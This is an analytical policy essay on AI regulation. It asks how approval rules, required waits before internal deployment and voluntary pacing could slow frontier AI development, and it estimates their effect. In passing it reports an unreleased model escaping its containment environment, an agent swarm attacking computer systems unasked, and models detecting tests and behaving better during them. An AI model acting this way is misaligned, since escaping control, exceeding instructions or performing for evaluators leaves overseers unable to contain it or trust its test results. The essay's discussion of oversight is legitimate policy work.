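A weakness of the EU's AI law is that most of its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that. Its preamble also generally excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

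The gap between the models AI companies have and the ones they release already matters. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If approval to release a model were hard to get, a company might keep more of its best models for itself. The public would then know less about what AI can do, and the company's research might hardly slow.

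Requiring approval before sale would still have some effect, because companies pay for chips partly with money from customers. A company that couldn't sell its new models would eventually have to spend less on training, unless investors made up the difference. But this would work slowly, perhaps too slowly in a takeoff that lasts eighteen months.

The FDA's control over clinical trials is a better model than its control over sales. Amodei has proposed a power to block a training run, which, like a clinical hold, would apply before there was anything to sell. To enforce it, someone outside the company would have to know what the company was doing, since it can use a new model internally without telling anyone. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. That access depends on Anthropic's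 consent, so it can't yet replace a legally required inspection.

### What a regulator could test

A drug trial is a narrow test of a fixed substance against a particular disease. AI regulators have no equivalent test for the risks that worry people most.

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval fits AI badly in several ways. It is hard to say what the product is, nobody can put reliable odds on the worst harms, harm can spread beyond the users, and many companies may help to develop and deploy one system. They leave approval open as an option, but think regulators would first need better tests and lessons from other kinds of AI rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a more favourable view in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), largely because the FDA's approach makes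 companies produce information that outsiders would otherwise never see. Phase 3 trials produced such information about medicines, and AI companies might have to produce it about their systems even if regulators seldom refused approval.

The product is hard to define because it keeps changing. Developers may update a model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools or train it further. Requiring approval for every change would create a constant backlog, but without any such requirement the model in use might soon have little in common with the one approved. A ban also has to define what it prohibits. Critics writing in Reason say the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

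Rare failures are a problem even with a perfectly clear definition. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each task, and testers see no failures in n tasks. They can be 95% confident that p is below the value for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

A model that passes 30,000 tests without a failure could still fail one task in 10,000. If customers give it 100 million tasks a day, it could fail 10,000 times a day. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. Unlike drugs, models can sometimes detect a test and may behave better during it.

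However, testers can often show that a model is dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software in two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. A test like this could trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards, but it can't prove that a model without the tested ability is safe in other ways.

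So it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, want AI developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, as nuclear operators must. If there were no accepted method for showing this, a cautious agency could withhold approval indefinitely, while an agency under political pressure could accept weak evidence and approve everything. The same wording could therefore slow AI under the first agency but not the second.

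### Money and the charge of regulatory capture

Investors left gene therapy when few of its treatments worked and none made much money, but AI companies already have paying customers. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who believe even a small part of that estimate will tolerate a good deal of regulation.

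If investors did leave, companies would probably cancel data centres and delay the largest training runs first, but keep selling their existing models. Their researchers would still have a product to work on, unlike many of those in gene therapy after 1999. A slump could also make chips cheap for any developer who wanted to continue, perhaps in a country with weaker rules.

Investors show little sign of fearing modest restraint. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the company's six-week delay and 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a six-week delay is very different from a refusal that lasts for years. OpenAI has made a larger sacrifice, at least nominally. Altman said in September that it wouldn't sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do.

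Delay also costs AI companies less than it cost utilities, which had no other use for a half-built reactor. An AI company that has to postpone or pause training can use its chips to serve customers or test its safeguards in the meantime. If it instead left $10 billion of chips idle for six weeks, it would waste about $230 million, assuming the chips last five years and so lose about $2 billion of value a year.

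Rules could still add a fixed cost to each model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argues that large laboratories can absorb such costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. If each model needed a $50 million assessment, for example, the cost of a $5 billion model would rise by 1%, but a $10 million model would become six times as expensive. The leading companies would hardly slow down and would have fewer competitors. European rules on GM crops had a similar effect, leaving the field largely to multinationals.

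This objection is good against a rule that covers every model, but much weaker against one that covers only frontier models. Making companies wait before they use their newest models for research would also hurt the leader most, since the companies behind it could keep catching up. Anthropic is currently the leader, as Karpf points out, so that part of the plan goes against its commercial interest. The risk of capture is greater if the companies help decide which tests count and who may run them. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

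Governments can't slow AI much by withholding research money, as NIH could with university biologists, because private companies pay for most of the work.

### Voluntary restraint in 1974 and now

Biologists honoured the moratorium of 1974 without any law. AI researchers and executives have made three prominent appeals since 2023.

| Appeal | Who made it | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
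| Berg letter, July 1974 | 11 biologists | Defer two types of experiment until experts had met | Scientists complied for seven months |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Thousands of researchers, executives and others | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading company announced a pause |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | No new federal law by early December |
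| Statements by laboratory heads, September 2026 | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | A slower pace, with the details still to settle | A voluntary accord and short delays at some companies |

The 2023 letter was as specific as the Berg letter, but most of the people who signed it weren't the ones who would have had to stop. Elon Musk signed it and announced a new AI company less than four months later. Amodei still thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

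People much closer to the work signed the 2026 employees' letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In this respect it resembles the Berg letter, which Cohen and Boyer signed although they had the most to gain from carrying on. But the employees didn't promise to stop anything. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked for tools that would let everyone slow down together. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also signed, added that laboratories should start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government.

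Within nine hours on 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law.

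AI companies have slowed down to some extent. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. (Parekh dates a pause at OpenAI to September, which may be the same one.) Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work during its delay, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and says it fixed over 18,000 security problems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. These steps don't show that the field as a whole slowed, because each company chose its own dates and its rivals could keep working during a pause.

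The biologists had some advantages that AI companies lack. They agreed to stop two specific types of experiment and expected to meet again within months. Most depended on public grants, and few had shareholders. They could also agree to stop without legal risk, whereas Amodei warns that some useful agreements between AI companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. An exemption would help, as would a way for each company to check that the others were complying.

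A public accident could create the pressure that voluntary appeals haven't. In September Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, hurting no one and doing little economic damage. The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it changed reactor rules within months because a regulator with power over every plant already existed. In the US, Congress would first have to create such a regulator for AI. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Democrats take control of both houses in January and are preparing legislation, but the president would still have to sign it.

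### Objections to the historical comparisons

Many experts think nuclear comparisons mislead. Critics cited by Hatz point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, spreads as software and comes mainly from private companies, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Speed is another difference. The NRC took about seven years to write its new rule for advanced reactors. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code.

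Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful because the two cases differ. For example, if inspectors can't find software the way they find uranium, that is a reason to look at chips instead. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support the prediction that rules like the NRC's would slow AI as much as they slowed reactors.

Other critics fear that AI rules would delay benefits by decades, as they believe happened with nuclear power and new medicines. Amodei takes this concern seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, a one-year delay would have to reduce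 the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.4 percentage points to offset those expected deaths, and a 30-year delay would have to reduce it by about 11 points.

People who think the chance of catastrophe is high will find the first figure easy to accept, provided the extra year makes AI safer. The second figure is much harder to justify. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against rules that nobody can loosen later, and an expiry date or a regular review would address part of it.

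Some people object that slowing down isn't enough. With half as many reactors, one would expect roughly half as many accidents. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of n projects does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for each project, assuming the projects are independent. If p is 10%, reducing the number of projects from ten to five lowers P from 65% to 41%. If p is 50%, the same reduction lowers it only from 99.9% to 97%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the driver has to stop, and that a 14-day wait barely touches the brakes.

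The formula supports Häggström if p stays the same however long developers take. Amodei's case depends on p falling as researchers learn to control their models. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against carelessly built AI, which would make one bad system less likely to be decisive. Neither side can settle this from the history of reactors or medicines, because a reactor accident can't spread copies of itself and a bad drug harms mainly the people who take it.

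### A judgement on each feature

| Feature | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Yes, if it covers training and internal use as well as sale |
| Visible choke point | Yes, if inspectors can see how companies use their chips and can act before anyone publishes the weights. A delay longer than the US lead also needs restraint in China |
| Burden of proof on developer | Yes, if the regulator decides beforehand what evidence would be enough |
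| Few, identifiable developers | Yes at the frontier, but less so for each capability as it gets cheaper |
| Control of funding | No, because private money pays for most of the work |
| Restrictive professional norms | Yes, if companies can legally agree to slow down and can check on each other |
| Public accident or scandal | Yes, if a regulator already has the power to respond |
| Large capital at risk from delay | Mostly no, because the chips can do other work |
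| Rules changed midway | Yes for models on a company's own servers, no for downloaded copies |
| Investor exit | Not at present, because expected profits are too large for modest rules to drive investors away |

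## How much a required wait would slow AI development

Requiring approval before sale would do little to slow a company that can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei addresses this by proposing a required wait before a company can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could later lengthen it substantially. Governments could adopt this rule before a takeoff begins.

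Suppose that each generation of models takes g months to build, and that each finished model must wait d months before it can help to build the next. A generation then takes g + d months instead of g, so the pace of development falls to

g / (g + d)

of its former level. The table treats a month as 30 days.

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
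| 18 months | 97% | 90% | 86% |
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 months | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. A fixed wait slows a fast field much more than a slow one. A 90-day wait for each generation limits a company to about four generations a year, even if building a model takes no time. By contrast, a single six-month pause delays every later model by six months but doesn't change the pace afterwards.

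A required wait limits the number of generations in a year, but not how much each one improves on the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time from one model to the successor it helps to build. Ord proves that capabilities can't rise without limit by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and a required wait would prevent it from shrinking that far. But progress can still accelerate if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. For example, four generations in a year with gains of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% would more than triple a model's capability.

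### How fast models are improving now

The most detailed evidence on current speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

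The main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident the cause isn't faster growth in computing power for training, and that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

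Anthropic's own estimates are similar. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research its model Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

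Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that AI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can evidently speed up progress a great deal, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is improving AI.

None of these measures gives the generation time, which largely determines how much a wait would slow progress. If a generation used to take six months and now takes three, a 90-day wait would bring it back to six and cancel the speed-up. If a generation still takes six months but brings twice the improvement it used to, the same wait would leave progress a third faster than before. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

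### Research during the wait

The simple formula assumes that research stops during each wait, but a company could continue its research using its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because the best AI already in use was only slightly behind the one being held back.

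Häggström had estimated 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six generations and no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that. Six generations was a guess, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much depends on what researchers can do with the older model. If research during the wait goes at a fraction w of full speed, the pace becomes

g / (g + (1 − w)d)

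If each generation takes three months, the wait is 60 days and w is 70%, the pace is 83% of its former level, compared with 60% if w were zero. The fraction w would probably fall during a takeoff, because a 60-day-old model would be further behind.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. It would probably require a longer one, because the delay per day of waiting falls as the wait gets longer (it was 2.6 days for the 14-day wait).

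Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a model in which a delay matters much more. They assume that AI already does all the research, and that each improvement reaches the AI workforce only after a delay D:

rate of improvement = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

A(t) is the quality of the newest software, and A(t−D) is the quality of the older version that does the research. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and c and k are constants. With no delay and the researchers' illustrative values, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. This means the equation stops describing anything possible shortly before then. With any fixed delay D, A stays finite. If D is three months, A has grown about tenfold by 16.65 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting value after about 33 months, compared with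 15.5 months without the delay.

This postpones the thousandfold improvement by well over a year, whereas Gould and Bostock found a delay of four months for a 60-day wait. Li and colleagues' equation probably overstates the wait's effect because it leaves out human researchers and the growing supply of chips, which would keep research going whatever version of the AI was available. Even with the wait, growth remains extremely fast, since in the long run the number of digits in A doubles about every 6.4 months.

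A wait slows development less if some improvements can avoid it. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that helps a model use tools and organise its work) in seconds. Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Exemptions could matter more. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety and security work, as Parekh notes, but research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. Lorica asks what would count as self-improvement. AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data, and regulators would have to decide where such routine help ends and self-improvement begins.

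Stronger measures produce longer delays. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That scenario is a recommendation and assumes that the governments succeed, so it isn't evidence that they would.

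### Several models at once

Companies could also develop several models side by side, as drug companies do, so that one finishes its wait every month. But each would still have to wait before contributing to a successor, so the generation time wouldn't get shorter.

Splitting a large improvement into many small ones is a more promising way around the rule, because Amodei's wait applies only to significantly more capable models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The wait would begin when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the version with an auditor, and the developer could keep training the model during the wait. If a company filed versions often, its researchers would always be using AI about d months behind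 its newest, much as in Li and colleagues' equation.

Banning further training during the wait would slow companies more, but annawang decided against it, partly because developers would submit fewer versions for testing. Training methods would also keep improving during the delay, which would allow faster progress afterwards.

### Chips and rivals

Better chips can shorten the time needed to build a model but not the required wait, so the wait becomes a larger part of each generation. But growing computing power makes a single pause less effective. Gan shows that a pause at the start of a takeoff delays the end by less than the pause's length, because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits. For example, if extra chips alone doubled the speed of research every year, a six-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay the end by only about 2.4 months.

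Competition makes it hard for a company to wait alone. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the top US laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that adopted a 60-day wait by itself could lose its lead to an American rival. If every US company had to wait, a 126-day delay would use up about four months of the lead over China.

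Estimates vary of how long the US could delay AI development without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone with a rival six months behind. The leader can stop for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it, partly because the model assumes the rival needs about 12 months to catch up. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, which will speed up research as AI does more of the research itself. A US delay would also slow China to the extent that China copies American models or, as the AI Futures Project points out, steals American methods.

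Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. This is compatible with the more optimistic estimates. The US can probably keep its lead through a 60-day wait, but mainly because the wait would delay AI very little.

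### Longer reviews and waivers

A fixed wait ends on a known date even if the regulator hasn't finished its work, so a staff shortage wouldn't lengthen it. If the regulator had to approve each model, a queue could form, as it did when the average wait for a reactor permit rose from 13 months to almost 38. If each generation of models took three months to develop, a review that grew from three months to nine would reduce the pace from 50% of its original level to 25%.

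Amodei's proposal allows for something in between, since the agency could extend the wait. annawang would start with a 10-day wait and possibly extend it to 90 days, because short tests may miss problems that appear only in long tasks or when many AI agents work together.

Political pressure to waive the wait would be strongest when AI is advancing fastest, because that is when the wait holds companies back most and when they and their governments most want to use the newest model. If half of all models received waivers, AI would advance at 67% of its original pace instead of 50%, assuming three-month generations and a 90-day wait. annawang would allow early use only in an emergency, for one named version and one specific incident. Companies can abandon voluntary waits more easily, and Amodei calls Anthropic's an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

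### Acting before a takeoff or during it

Governments that wait for clear evidence of a takeoff may have little time left to write a rule. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every new idea in AI research and must decide whether ideas are arriving at a steady or an increasing rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each idea improves AI by 1%, the observer can tell with about ten months left, or about 60% of the expected time to the explosion. If each idea doubles AI's capability, the observer needs to see about nine ideas, which leaves less than two months.

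Real observers know much less. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could miss most of the recent acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this judgement nearly four months after that date.

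Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows development, and thinks that avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or very strict pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. Even someone who expects a later date could favour adopting a required wait now, because it would slow development little before a takeoff, when generations are long. If generations get shorter, the wait automatically has a larger effect, so nobody has to recognise the takeoff in time.

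The case against acting early is that regulators may choose the wrong target, which is half of Collingridge's dilemma. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game such a limit. For instance, a model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also misses improvements made after the first stage of training.

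A required wait is less tied to one measure, but regulators still have to decide which models are significantly more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The rule could also become obsolete if models learned continuously from their work, because there might be no completion date from which to count the wait.

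Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warns in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse. That risk is a good reason to review an early rule often, but a weaker reason to delay it, because a legislature that acts during a takeoff will have less time to get the details right.

### Signs that a wait is working

Benchmark scores alone would probably not be enough to detect the effect of a wait. If each model generation takes six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow progress by at most 7%. That is far too little to detect when METR's estimate of current speed ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, with a central value of 1.9. A 126-day delay to a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months would lower the average pace by about 19%. This would reduce the central estimate to about 1.5, which is still within the margin of error.

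More direct evidence would come from inside the companies. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has said a slowdown would need a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had slowed. Records of computer use could show whether a model still in its required wait had done any research on future models. If the rule was working, the time from a model's completion to the completion of the first successor it helped build would also get longer, or at least shrink less than the time spent on training and experiments.

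Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies divide their computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable. If that share rose after a wait began, the company might be making up for weaker AI researchers by running more experiments.

Regulators could also compare companies that have to wait with similar ones that don't. This would help separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a new method, like the one that sped up progress in 2024. The comparison would be misleading if the companies that didn't have to wait learned less because their rivals had slowed down. It would be most informative if regulators recorded generation times for about a year before the rule took effect.
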